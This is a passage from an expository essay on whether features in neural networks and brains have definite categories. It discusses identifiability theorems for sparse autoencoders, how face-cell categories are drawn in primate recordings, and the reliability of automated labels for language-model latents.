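| Dog, not French | 90 | 90 | 180 | 90 | 127.3 |
| French and dog | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 14.1 |
| Neither | 810 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 370 | 200 | 268.7 |

The standard sparse autoencoder penalises the sum of absolute values, and no other pair of perpendicular axes gives a lower sum than the feature directions. Sparsity is one kind of departure from the normal distribution. Independent component analysis, an older family of methods, can recover feature directions from other kinds, provided that the features are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed.

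Sparsity can also select the wrong directions. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 texts are French texts about dogs, 50 are French only and 50 are about dogs only. The total is now 1,900 along the feature directions and 1,414 along the unit axes, so the penalty is lower for a description that gives "French text about a dog" its own direction. In this example, that happens whenever more than about 41% of the texts with either feature have both. A proof that a method finds the true features therefore has to limit how often features occur together.

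### A theorem about sparse features

Such a proof appears in work by Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. Their motivating example is a language model that has to predict the word "burglary" from a sentence about a muddy footprint and a broken window. They assume that the activation is a mixture of one direction for the footprint and another for the window. For all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a dataset, they write

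$$X = HV.$$

This is *h* = *Wf* for many tokens at once. Each row of *X* is the activation at one token, each row of *V* is a feature direction, and *H* contains the nonnegative amount of each feature at each token. Researchers can observe *X* but not *H* or *V*.

Some ambiguities in *V* are unavoidable. The order of the features is arbitrary, and so is their scale, because doubling a direction and halving its amounts leaves *X* the same. A direction may also be a positive combination of others, so one description has a single feature along (1, 1) where another has two, along (1, 0) and (0, 1).

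Chen and colleagues allow for these ambiguities in their definition of *identifiable*, which in general means that the data and the stated assumptions determine the answer, up to harmless changes. If *V* is identifiable, any other description that fits the same data and meets the same conditions must contain either the same directions or a finer version of them, in which each original direction is a combination of its own separate group of directions. Small errors in the angles are allowed. The true set is then the smallest of the sets that fit the data and meet the conditions.

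Their first theorem says that an identifiable set exists if the data meet four conditions, where *n* is the number of features.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Each token has at most a fixed number of features, however large *n* is |
| Non-degeneracy | When a feature is present, its average amount is not negligible |
| Low co-occurrence | Among the tokens with one feature, any other feature is present in far less than 1/√*n* of them |
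| Incoherence | Any two feature directions are almost at right angles |

With 10,000 features, 1/√*n* is 1%. To see why the conditions help, suppose we average the activations at every token that has the footprint feature. The footprint direction contributes to all of them, while any other feature contributes to far fewer than 1%, so the average points almost exactly along the footprint direction. The proof finds a matrix that similarly recovers all the directions from the data. This works even if there are more features than dimensions, and the error in the angles shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

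This theorem shows that the data determine the directions, but it doesn't show how to find them, because nobody knows in advance which tokens have the footprint feature. A second theorem covers a simplified sparse autoencoder in which each latent has a fixed negative bias that keeps it inactive on most tokens. Chen and colleagues also assume that the feature directions are random, that no feature is much rarer than the others, that each feature is sometimes strong, and that there are enough latents. Under these assumptions, with high probability, every feature has a latent whose direction almost matches the feature's after a fixed number of training steps.

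The theorem requires roughly a million times as many latents as features when tokens have three equally strong features and each latent is active on 1% of tokens. Simulations succeeded with only a few times as many. Chen and colleagues explain that the proof treats the latents as independent, but in practice, once one latent has learned a feature, the others no longer gain by learning it too.

The limit on co-occurrence matters outside the proof too. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√*n*, or about 6%.

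### Categories inside other categories

The limit on co-occurrence excludes any network whose features include both a category and its subcategory, such as "animal" and "dog". If a network had features for "face" and "whole face", "face" would be present in 100% of the inputs with "whole face", because every whole face is a face. The theorem requires well under 1% for a network with 10,000 features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that co-occurrence is often large when one concept correlates strongly with another.

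"Whole face" and "partial face" could both be in the set, because no single face is both. Incoherence would then require the network to represent them along almost perpendicular directions. If it represented them along the same direction, with larger values for whole faces, they would count as one feature. In this case the realist has a definite answer, because the geometry of the activations determines whether there is one category or two, regardless of anyone's purposes.

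The theorem identifies the vehicle and how it responds to the data, but it does not determine what to call the feature. If every face in the data is upright, the choice between "face" and "upright face" is as open as it was for the trained network.

### Breaking the tie without sparsity

In *Beyond ICA*, Wu (2026) starts from different assumptions. Hidden values produce the data through an unknown map, and the task is to recover both. The hidden values fall into clusters, each with a normal distribution. The map divides the space of hidden values into regions and applies a different linear rule, plus a shift, in each region, as a ReLU network does.

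Wu's proof works by excluding *symmetries*, changes that leave everything looking the same. A round cloud has many, because any rotation preserves it. There are three main conditions:

- No change of coordinates that consists of a matrix and a shift may map the collection of clusters onto itself. Two round clusters of equal size would fail, because we could swap them.
- Each rule must have a boundary in the data where it alone starts or stops applying.
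- No two combinations of a cluster and a rule may produce the same normal distribution in the data.

Under these conditions, the data determine the distribution of the hidden values and the map, but only up to an invertible matrix and a shift. This matrix can be chosen as freely as *R* in the linear layer, so the data still don't favor "French" and "dog" over "French plus dog" and "dog minus French". To reduce the ambiguity to order, scale and shift, Wu must also assume that the hidden values are independent within each cluster. In a cluster of news articles, for example, knowing that an article is in French would not help us predict whether it mentions a dog.

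The two papers cover different kinds of network. Wu does not assume sparsity and allows a nonlinear map, but the hidden values have as many dimensions as the data, which rules out superposition. Chen and colleagues allow superposition but assume the features add up. Wu also assumes we know the data distribution exactly, and does not prove any training procedure finds the answer.

Wu also distinguishes knowing the map from knowing the hidden value behind a particular observation. If the map takes absolute values, an observation of 3 could come from a hidden value of 3 or −3. A researcher could know the map and the distribution of hidden values perfectly and still not know which value produced that observation. The researcher can recover the value in every case only if the map never sends two hidden values to the same observation.

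### What the theorems prove about real networks

Both results assume that features of a particular kind generated the data. Under that assumption, the data determine those features up to the stated ambiguities, and in the setting of Chen and colleagues a method can find them. Neither result shows that a trained network has features of that kind. Shi and colleagues make the same point about applying such theorems to real activations. Either the assumptions must hold, or someone must prove that the result still holds when they fail, and finding a latent with a recognisable label does not establish either.

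The usual methods may also fail to find a true set of features, even if one exists. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Cui and colleagues, in which the best possible solution to a sparse autoencoder's objective recovered the true features only when they were extremely sparse.

The uniqueness in these theorems is also limited. Chen and colleagues show that no other *sparse and nearly perpendicular* set fits the data. The comparison does not include descriptions that use clusters or features that contain one another. A pluralist about decompositions could accept the theorem and still ask why the true features should have the properties that make them easy to identify.

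Realists can partly check the assumptions. Chen and colleagues' definition requires only that a suitable *H* and *V* exist, so finding a pair that meets every condition and reproduces the activations exactly would show that the data qualify. In practice, sparse autoencoders leave some reconstruction error. Several conditions also describe what happens as the number of features grows, so a network with a fixed number of features cannot strictly satisfy or violate them.

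Realists can also reply that success across independent networks would be evidence for the assumptions. If no set of features were privileged, there would be little reason to expect separately trained networks to yield the same directions. The theorems predict such agreement if the networks share sparse features of the assumed kind. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives a reason to expect shared features, since brains and networks face similar constraints from their tasks and data. De Varda and colleagues cite a related argument by Cao and Yamins that harder tasks have fewer solutions and so push networks towards the same ones.

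This argument is reasonable, and researchers can test it by training again from different random starting points or with dictionaries of different sizes. The strength of any agreement as evidence depends on what the networks and methods have in common. In the example with 900 French texts about dogs, a sparse autoencoder would tend to learn the direction for "French text about a dog" in every network that carried the two features at right angles. The runs would all make the same mistake because they shared a penalty and a collection of texts.

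Agreement is therefore better evidence when the systems differ more. De Varda and colleagues included Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, and it showed the same advantage for unit axes. Brains differ from language models much more, but the correlations between brain measurements and single units were below 0.1. Each measurement also came from a small volume of brain tissue containing very many neurons, so it can't show that any one neuron shares a feature with a unit in a language model.

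## Where does a face cell's category end?

Face cells are a good test of whether more recording can settle where a unit's category ends, because neuroscientists have recorded from them since the early 1970s with ever larger sets of images. These recordings have not settled the question. Researchers have to decide which cells are face cells before they can study them, and that decision affects what they find.

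Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, counted a cell as face-selective if its strongest response to a face was more than twice its strongest response to any other image and the difference was statistically significant. They showed two macaques 23 faces and 45 other photographs while recording from 14 such cells. On average, a cell's firing rate carried 0.39 bits about which of 20 faces the monkey saw, but only 0.07 bits about which of 20 other images it saw. Rolls and Tovee concluded that the cells represent which face is present, and presented their methods as an objective way to specify what a brain region represents.

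Their rule uses the ratio of a cell's response to the most effective face to its response to the most effective non-face. Suppose a cell fires 50 spikes a second for its best face and 20 for its best non-face, a picture of leaves. It passes, but if the researchers add a picture of a clock that makes it fire 30 spikes a second, it fails, though the cell hasn't changed. Judged by this ratio alone, adding non-faces can only remove cells from the category, and adding faces can only admit them.

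The rule also makes a low figure for non-faces likely. A cell passes only if all its responses to non-faces are less than half its best response to a face, so those responses have less room to differ. The choice of images matters too. The non-faces showed woodland, countryside and food, with few manufactured objects. Four scenes contained small people, and some cells responded to them, so Rolls and Tovee excluded those scenes from the non-face group when they calculated the information. One of the 23 "faces" was the back of a head. These decisions are reasonable, but each one sets part of the boundary before the measurement starts.

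The 0.39 bits don't show that the cells' category is "face". A cell that fired at the same high rate for every face and never for anything else would carry no information about which of 20 faces was present, or which of 20 other images. It would carry one bit if the set were ten faces and ten other images. The real cells carried 0.7 bits about a similar mixed set, but this figure includes information about the differences among faces as well as the difference between faces and other things.

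Those differences among faces were large. One cell, which fired 20 spikes a second at rest, responded strongly to two faces and weakly to some others, and for a few faces its rate fell below the resting rate. The 14 cells together did not sort the images neatly into faces and non-faces either. When Rolls and Tovee grouped the images by how similarly the cells responded to them, three faces in profile separated from everything else first. One later cluster of 21 images contained 19 faces, a picture of leaves and a picture of fruit, and the images of hands were part of a separate small cluster. These results rule out the possibility that the cells respond equally to any face, but leave open many narrower and vaguer categories.

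### How many cells pass the test

In macaques, face cells cluster in small regions of the temporal lobe called *face patches*, which researchers can find with a brain scan. In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) recorded from 286 cells in the middle face patches of three macaques and classed 94% as face-selective. They tested the cells with 16 faces, 64 objects and 16 scrambled patterns.

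In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026), Shi, Bi and colleagues recorded from 310 visually responsive cells in the middle lateral face patch. Only 54.5% reached their threshold for face selectivity, a *d′* of 0.2. This threshold is low: if a cell's responses to faces and to objects follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen face evokes a stronger response than a randomly chosen object only 56% of the time. The gap between 94% and 54.5% has several possible causes, because the two studies used different images, electrodes and thresholds. Still, the lower figure is a reason to doubt that nearly all cells in the middle face patch are face cells.

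The choice of significance threshold alone can change which cells count as face-selective. *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron responses* reports recordings from two people who were shown six images a second, with faces appearing 1.2 times a second. Researchers classed a cell as face-selective if its firing changed significantly at the rate at which faces appeared. At a significance level of 0.05, 51 of 52 responsive cells in one participant and 110 of 127 in the other were face-selective. At 0.01, the numbers fell to 45 and 99, so 17 cells no longer counted as face-selective even though their responses were the same. A cell could also qualify by firing less for faces, because the test detects any regular difference.

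The threshold matters less for a cell that passes every test than for one that falls close to it. But even in the clearest cases, passing shows only that faces drove the cell more than the other images in the set did. To find out why, researchers have to break faces into parts or use images without faces.

### Parts, wholes and upright faces

Freiwald and colleagues used cartoon faces, which are easy to take apart. The cartoons were a fair substitute for photographs, since they produced 83% of the average response to real faces, while objects produced 17%. Each cartoon had seven parts: hair, outline, eyes, irises, eyebrows, nose and mouth. The researchers recorded from 33 cells while showing all 128 combinations of these parts, from the complete face to a blank background.

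Each cell's response depended on one to four of the parts. The separate effects of the parts accounted for 52% of the variation in response, and interactions between pairs of parts accounted for another 18%. No cell needed a whole face, and many fired at their maximum rate for several incomplete faces as well as the whole one. "Whole face" is therefore the wrong description of when these cells fire.

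Face cells' firing rates carry more detail about a facial feature when the rest of the face is present. In one experiment, researchers varied 19 measurements of a cartoon face, such as the distance between the eyes and the size of the irises. The firing of 90% of 272 cells changed with at least one measurement, and these cells responded to 2.8 measurements on average. The researchers then tested 49 cells by varying a single measurement, first with the whole face and then with the rest of the face removed. Fourteen cells stopped responding to the measurement when the rest of the face was removed. The other 35 still responded, but their firing changed 2.2 times as much with the whole face present. If a wider gap between the eyes added 5 spikes a second on its own, it would add 11 inside a face.

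Turning the cartoons upside down had a similar effect. Across 48 cells, the total number of measurements that cells followed fell from 131 to 98. No cell still followed the eyebrows, and some began to follow the mouth, which most had not followed in upright faces. In an upside-down face, the mouth is roughly where the eyes and eyebrows usually are. Freiwald and colleagues suggest that the cells compare each image with a template of an upright face, and so treat whatever is in the upper part as eyes.

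The category's edge therefore depends on which aspect of the response we measure. Parts of faces and upside-down faces are inside it if we measure whether the cell fires, but upright whole faces are a special case if we measure how well the firing rate tracks the details. This result refines the label "face" rather than refuting it, because "responds to faces" never specified which aspect of the response it meant.

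In 62% of the tuning curves, the response peaked at the most extreme value the researchers tried. Some of these values lie outside the range of living primates, including eyes so close together that they almost merged. If a cell fires more and more as the eyes move apart, its best stimulus is not a typical face, and nothing in its response marks where the cartoon stops being a believable face.

Cells in other patches also depend on parts, but in different ways. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream are consistent with hierarchical error signals* reports that cells in a more posterior region respond mainly to features around the eye. The researchers screened 82 images, many with the parts in abnormal positions, and found 21 arrangements that each produced more than 90% of the response to a correctly arranged face. If "face" or "whole face" means that the parts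 must be in the right places, neither label fits these cells. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* describes cells in the anterior patches that also depended mostly on single parts when researchers exchanged the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of different macaques in realistic images. Looking for one category that all face cells share would therefore be a mistake.

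### Bodies and hidden faces

The category might also extend beyond the face. In *Whole-agent selectivity within the macaque face-processing system*, Fisher and Freiwald (2015) examined whether the system responds to whole agents, meaning animals with face and body together. If it does, a label like "animal that may be watching me" would be as reasonable as "face".

Arcaro and colleagues point out that earlier experiments had generally found that face cells do not respond to bodies, but those experiments had shown objects alone, without the surroundings in which animals normally see them. The responses to hidden faces described earlier came from photographs of whole scenes, in which a body indicated where the face should be. A person's hat or a box could therefore be inside the cell's category in one picture and outside it in another, depending on what was underneath.

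Shi and colleagues similarly found that animal bodies without a visible face produced a stronger average response than some faces did. The label "visible facial features" doesn't fit the responses to these bodies or to hidden faces, because no facial features were visible. "Face" fits the hidden faces, because an animal whose face is behind a box still has a face. "Place where a face is likely" fits them too, along with cases where there turns out to be no face. Recordings can distinguish these two labels only if researchers include a convincing body that has no face at all, and even then one could say that the cell represents a face and responded in error.

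### Images that people do not see as faces

A direct way to test whether "face" is the right category for these cells is to search for something else that activates them just as strongly. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) did this in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, using a program called XDream. It shows a monkey a set of synthetic images, uses a cell's responses to choose the next set, and repeats this until the images activate the cell strongly. An artificial network generates the images, which do not have to look like any real object.

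The researchers selected cells in a central part of the inferotemporal cortex whose average response to faces was more than three times their average response to objects. They excluded a posterior face patch because its cells often respond to single eyes. The 39 images that evolved from the selected cells drove them about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One cell fired 64 spikes a second for its evolved images, compared with 26 for human faces and 18 for monkey faces.

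The researchers then asked people about the images in six experiments. The table shows two of the measures. The "stylised" faces are photographs that the researchers converted into the image generator's style, to check that people could recognise a face in that style.

| Images | Share of answers that there is a face | Average rating for "faceness", from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
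| Stylised faces | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved from face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved from other cells | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of objects | 5% | 1.2 |

When people had to describe an image from a face cell in one word, 14% said "monkey", the most common answer, and only 4% said "face". Bardon and colleagues conclude that the cells respond to visual properties that faces tend to have, not to faces as a meaningful category.

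This shows that a face cell can respond strongly to images that aren't recognisable as faces. If the evolved images count as non-faces, many of these cells would also fail Rolls and Tovee's rule, because their best non-face would be about as effective as their best face. However, Bardon and colleagues acknowledge that the cells belonged to monkeys and the judges were human. Monkeys might see the images as more face-like than humans do, or less.

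The cells' responses are still related to faces. The team also collected ratings of how face-like people found 131 photographs of faces, animals and objects. The firing of face cells rose with the ratings, with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with −0.07 for non-face cells. Even among photographs of plain objects, the correlation was stronger in more face-selective cells. Evolved images, however, produced much more firing than their low ratings would predict. People's judgments of how face-like something looks therefore predict the firing moderately well for ordinary photographs, but a deliberate search can find images for which they fail.

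### Predicting face cells from objects

If a face cell responds to properties that many things share to some degree, its responses to objects should predict how strongly it prefers faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* by recording in and around macaque face patches while the monkeys viewed hundreds of objects. The pattern of weak and moderate responses to objects predicted how strongly each site preferred faces. It also contained information about the cells' tuning that their responses to faces did not. Colour and simple shape properties could not explain the link.

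*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* extends the argument to photographs in which people see a face that isn't there. The researchers described each image using a convolutional network already trained to recognise objects. They fitted a model of each site's responses using only images without a real or illusory face, and the model could still account for the preference for illusory faces. Individual details, such as the dark holes in a leather belt or the round yolk of an egg, mattered more than a face-like arrangement. "Things that look like faces to people" is therefore a poor label for these sites, even though it seems to describe their preferences well.

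Both results suit the idea that a face cell responds along a direction in a space of visual properties. The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces* describes an earlier version of the idea from Doris Tsao's laboratory, which reconstructed faces from the activity of 205 cells on the assumption that each cell measures faces along its own axis. In symbols,

$$r = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f},$$

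where **f** is a list of the image's properties, **c** is the cell's preferred direction and *r* is its response. If **c** is (0.8, 0.6), an image with the properties (1, 1) gives a response of 1.4, and so does one with the properties (1.75, 0). The images may look quite different, but the cell treats them alike. A direction also has no natural end. Faces lie far along it, clocks lie some way along it, and an evolved image may lie further along than any face. Anyone who wants a category has to choose a cutoff.

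Shi and colleagues tested whether a single preferred direction could explain a cell's responses to both faces and objects. They presented 1,525 human faces and 1,392 objects, and described each image with 60 numbers taken from a late layer of AlexNet, an artificial network trained to classify objects. For each cell, they worked out one preferred direction from its responses to objects and another from its responses to faces. If a single direction were enough, the two should have matched.

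Among the 151 cells for which both the face model and the object model worked, the two models gave different directions. The directions from objects nearly all pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, but those from faces varied widely. Neither model could predict a cell's responses to the other kind of image. The same analysis gave matching directions for artificial units that each have a single direction, so the mismatch is unlikely to come from the method.

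Timing explains most of the difference between the directions for faces and objects. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the two directions agreed, and a cell fired more the closer the image lay to the faces. At around 100 milliseconds, the direction for faces changed within 20 milliseconds, while the direction for objects stayed the same. In the two main dimensions of the space, the direction for faces reversed in 62% of cells, so faces that had made a cell fire relatively strongly now made it fire relatively weakly. Cells also developed new sensitivities to facial details, which helped the researchers use the activity of many cells to distinguish individuals.

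This result means that one fixed direction can't fully describe a face cell. It is compatible with the finding of Vinken and colleagues, who predicted how much a cell prefers faces to objects, because the early response carries that preference and the later change is in how the cell ranks faces against each other. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, thinks such findings mean giving up strict definitions in which a cell has one fixed response to certain stimuli. A cell's label may then need to include a time as well as a category. Counting spikes over half a second, as Rolls and Tovee did, would mix the two codes or miss most of the early one.

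The switch can also be used to draw the boundary without asking people what looks like a face. Shi and colleagues scored each image by whether the cells that responded most at first later responded least. Human and monkey faces triggered the switch reliably, dog faces gave mixed results, and illusory faces had weaker effects. Bodies without a visible face, such as a masked animal, did not trigger it even when they made the cells fire more than some faces did. Some degraded pictures of faces, such as a blurry one, triggered it despite a weak response. Firing rates would suggest the opposite classification for these images.

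This is the best evidence so far that the face patches themselves distinguish faces as a separate kind, since the score doesn't depend on how the researchers sorted the images. But the score is graded, so it can't be used to determine whether a dog's face belongs to the category. Many cells outside the face patches also changed direction for the images they preferred, though usually less consistently. The change may therefore be a general way of moving from rough to fine distinctions, with "face" as the clearest example.

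### Regions of face space in human cells

Deeper in the brain, some cells do seem to have a category with a boundary. Cao, Wang and colleagues (*Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, 2025) studied the amygdala and hippocampus, which are involved in emotion and memory. Their main experiment used 500 photographs of 50 celebrities and recordings from 12 neurosurgical patients. They analysed 1,577 cells.

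Of these, 155 responded selectively to particular people. A cell counted as selective if its response to at least one celebrity was two standard deviations above its average response to all the celebrities. Fifty-three cells met this criterion for only one person, and 102 met it for several. Earlier researchers had explained why a cell responds to several people by the associations between them, as with a cell that responds to both Bill and Hillary Clinton. Cao and colleagues asked whether the people might simply look alike.

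The researchers used a network trained to recognise faces to place the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar faces close together. They then marked the regions where a cell fired more than it did when they shuffled its responses among the photographs. For 42 of the 102 cells, all the celebrities the cell was selective for lay in a single region. A broader search found 417 cells with such a region, but only 104 of them were among the 155 cells selective for people. The regions typically covered between 2.5% and 11% of the map. They also predicted responses to new faces, including strangers' faces, so the responses did not depend on knowing the person. Few cells had firing rates that tracked position along a direction on the map, no more than chance would produce.

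The findings rule out the possibility that these cells represent a particular person, but not that they represent association in general. People tend to rate celebrities who look alike as connected, so explanations based on appearance and association overlap. When the researchers compared the two explanations in 62 cells that responded to several people, only appearance fitted 16 cells, only association fitted 6, both fitted 21 and neither fitted 19.

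The edges of the regions are less definite than they look on a map, because they depend on the network that arranged the faces and on the significance level the researchers chose. The main experiment used only faces, so we can't tell from it whether a region extends to other objects. For example, a cell that responds to round, pale faces might also respond to a round, pale clock.

### Was "face" the wrong category?

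These experiments support two opposing readings. According to Bardon and colleagues, "face" is the wrong category, and the cells respond to visual properties that faces happen to share. A defender of "face" can answer that the evolved images are the wrong test. Those properties and faces occur together outside the laboratory, so what the cells represent should be judged by their responses to ordinary views.

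Counting evolved images as non-faces can make a face cell seem much less reliable. Suppose a monkey has 10,000 ordinary views, 1,000 of which include a face, and a cell fires for 90% of the views with a face and 1% of the rest. It fires 990 times, and 91% of those firings are to a face. If we add 1,000 evolved images that also make the cell fire 90% of the time, that share falls to 48%, even though the cell and the ordinary views haven't changed. Monkeys see evolved images only when scientists make them, which is a good reason to leave these images out when measuring the cell's reliability.

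However, if faces and face-like shapes always go together in ordinary views, those views support both labels equally and give no reason to prefer "face". Defenders of "face" need a further argument, such as that later parts of the brain use the cells to find faces. In that case, the cells' responses to the evolved images are errors, much like a frog's response to a pellet. Critics who prefer "face-like shapes" count the same responses as correct. The table shows how each label would classify four kinds of image.

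| Image | Typical response of face cells | If the content is "face" | If the content is "face-like shapes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a face | Strong | Correct | Correct |
| Evolved image | About as strong as for a face | Error | Correct |
| Animal's face hidden by an object | Present but late | Correct | Error |
| Illusory face in an object | Moderate | Error | Correct |

Neither label makes every response correct. The hidden faces are a particular problem for the critic, because they occur in ordinary scenes but show no facial shape. The critic could add the outline of a body to the relevant shapes, but that makes the description longer, and its parts belong together only because they are all signs of a face. The defender has a problem with objects such as clocks and belts. These also occur in ordinary views, so restricting the reference class to such views does not remove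 every false alarm.

Describing a face cell by a direction does not require deciding which of its responses are correct, because a direction describes how much the cell fires and not what it is for. A direction also predicts the cell's response to a new object better than a category does. But the direction depends on the images and the artificial network used to define the space, and no single direction describes both the early and the late response to a face.

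Further recording has ruled out the claims that face cells fire only for whole faces, that only recognisable faces drive them strongly, and that each cell has one fixed direction. Other findings, such as the stronger tuning in upright faces and the late switch, show which part of the response a label applies to. Testing more images would not settle the dispute about evolved images, because both sides expect the same firing and disagree only about whether to call it an error.

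## Can the label on a network unit be trusted?

Researchers can show a monkey only a limited number of photographs when studying face cells, but they can test a language model's unit on millions of texts and write new ones in seconds. Because there are too many units to inspect by hand, they usually use software to label them. A good label could mean that the description correctly predicts when a latent is active, or that the latent is one of the network's own features, but most of the evidence supports only the first claim.

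### How software writes and scores a label

In 2023 Bills and colleagues used one language model to describe the individual neurons of another, and researchers soon applied the method to sparse autoencoders. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used a typical version in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). For each of 200 randomly chosen latents, they collected up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly. They gave these to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which wrote a short description such as "math expressions".

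A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then received the description and 100 test texts. The latent was active on 50 of them, at various strengths, and inactive on the other 50, which were randomly selected. The second copy predicted whether the latent was active on each text, and the label's score was the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score about 0.5. In other versions of this test, the second model predicts the strength of each activation, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Neither score measures the latent's effect on the model's output.

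### Strong and weak activations

A label based on the top texts may fit only those texts. Suppose researchers measure a latent's activation on 10,000 texts. It is 8 or more on the 100 texts in French, between 4 and 7 on 150 texts in Spanish or Italian, between 1 and 3 on 750 texts in other foreign languages, and zero on the 9,000 texts in English. All the top texts are in French, so the software labels the latent "French".

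A label's *precision* is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the latent. Its *recall* is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the label. Both depend on how strong an activation must be to count. The table gives precision first and recall second.

| Activation that counts as active | Active texts | "French" | "French, Spanish or Italian" | "Not in English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
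| 8 or more | 100 | 100%, 100% | 40%, 100% | 10%, 100% |
| 4 or more | 250 | 100%, 40% | 100%, 100% | 25%, 100% |
| Anything above 0 | 1,000 | 100%, 10% | 100%, 25% | 100%, 100% |

The label "French" is perfect for strong activations but misses 90% of the texts that activate the latent at all. Each of the other two labels is perfect at a lower threshold. If a tester drew 50 active texts from the whole range, only about five would be in French, and the label would score 0.55. If the tester drew them from the strongest activations, the label would score 1.

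The test does not determine which threshold to use. If the category boundary depends on how the network uses the unit, the choice of threshold depends on whether later layers respond to the unit's weak activations.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a latent, from an autoencoder for the language model Llama 3.1, that is labeled as being about climate change and its impacts but is active on more than 96% of all tokens. The label may well fit the latent's strongest activations, but it cannot describe most of the others.

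### One BERT unit with three descriptions

The choice of texts can change a unit's label even if the threshold stays the same. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an early language model whose final layer turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They ranked the sentences in several collections by one of these numbers, the activation of unit 221.

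The Quora sentences that activated the unit most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a collection of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described a historical event. Those from a collection of novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have confidently written a label that was wrong for the other two.

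The researchers then checked how common this was. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from the top of a ranking or had been chosen at random. The table shows the number of sets in which both annotators found a pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking for a unit | 25 | 20 (80%) | 8% |
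| Top of the ranking for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 18% |
| Random selection | 29 | 4 (14%) | 38% |

The annotators found fewer patterns in the random selections, so they were not simply seeing patterns everywhere. But random directions produced patterns as often as the units did. Even if every direction the network really uses produced a pattern, a researcher who thought there was a 50% chance that the network used a certain direction should raise that estimate to only 55% after seeing a pattern, because 82% of random directions produce one too.

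Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activations. Sentences from each collection occupy their own region, and nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings. The sentences furthest along any direction are often close together, so they share a topic even if the direction doesn't represent it. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy are in Alpine valleys and those in Norway are on an Arctic coast, but "north" means neither "valley" nor "coast". Annotators also differed in how readily they found patterns. One found 27 in 30 sets, and another found 23 in 40.

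The same study found evidence that some directions have a stable meaning. The researchers divided each unit's activations into five bands and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each band. For 1.9% of unit-token pairs, the token became either steadily more common or steadily less common from band to band in all four collections they used. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would do so in one collection, and almost none in all four. Lists of top sentences are a poor way to find such directions, because the sentences may have many other things in common.

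### Dictionaries with random directions

Researchers designed sparse autoencoders to find directions with clearer meanings, so BERT's units are not a fair test of them. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder's usual scores depend on learning its directions. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions in which they restricted one part to random values.

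In one version, the decoder directions did not change during training. In another, each direction could change only if its *cosine* with its starting direction stayed at or above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A third version had a random, fixed encoder, so training could not change the direction along which each latent read the activations.

They used the labelling test and two others. *Sparse probing* picks the latent that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and tests how well that latent alone can classify examples. In RAVEL, researchers edit the latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, for example, and check whether it still says people in Paris speak French.

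In the main results, the random versions scored close to fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But these figures do not all come from the same random version, as the results for one common design show. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

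| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version that nearly matched the trained autoencoder on probing did much worse on editing. The version that matched it on editing scored 0.88 on interpretability, but its directions could change during training.

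That freedom matters more than a limit of 0.8 suggests. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular feature direction. A decoder direction that stays within the limit can still turn enough to resemble the feature substantially, with a cosine of about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3. The RAVEL score fell to 0.68 but was still well above the score for fixed directions, so even a small amount of learning seems to raise the score considerably. In a later layer of the same model, however, the fixed directions did nearly as well on RAVEL as the trained ones, scoring 0.49 against 0.51.

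In the versions with restricted decoders, training still shaped the encoder, which determines when a latent is active. A label describes this activity, so a latent can have a sensible, learned pattern of activity even if its direction is nearly random. When the researchers fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. This version most resembles the random directions in BERT, 82% of which produced a pattern. The models and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but finding something in common among ten top sentences is probably easier than predicting activity across its whole range.

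There are further reasons for caution:

- The fixed decoder directions in the table were not completely arbitrary, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same overall shape as the real activations.
- The interpretability scores come from a single training run.
- With three runs for each version, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing.

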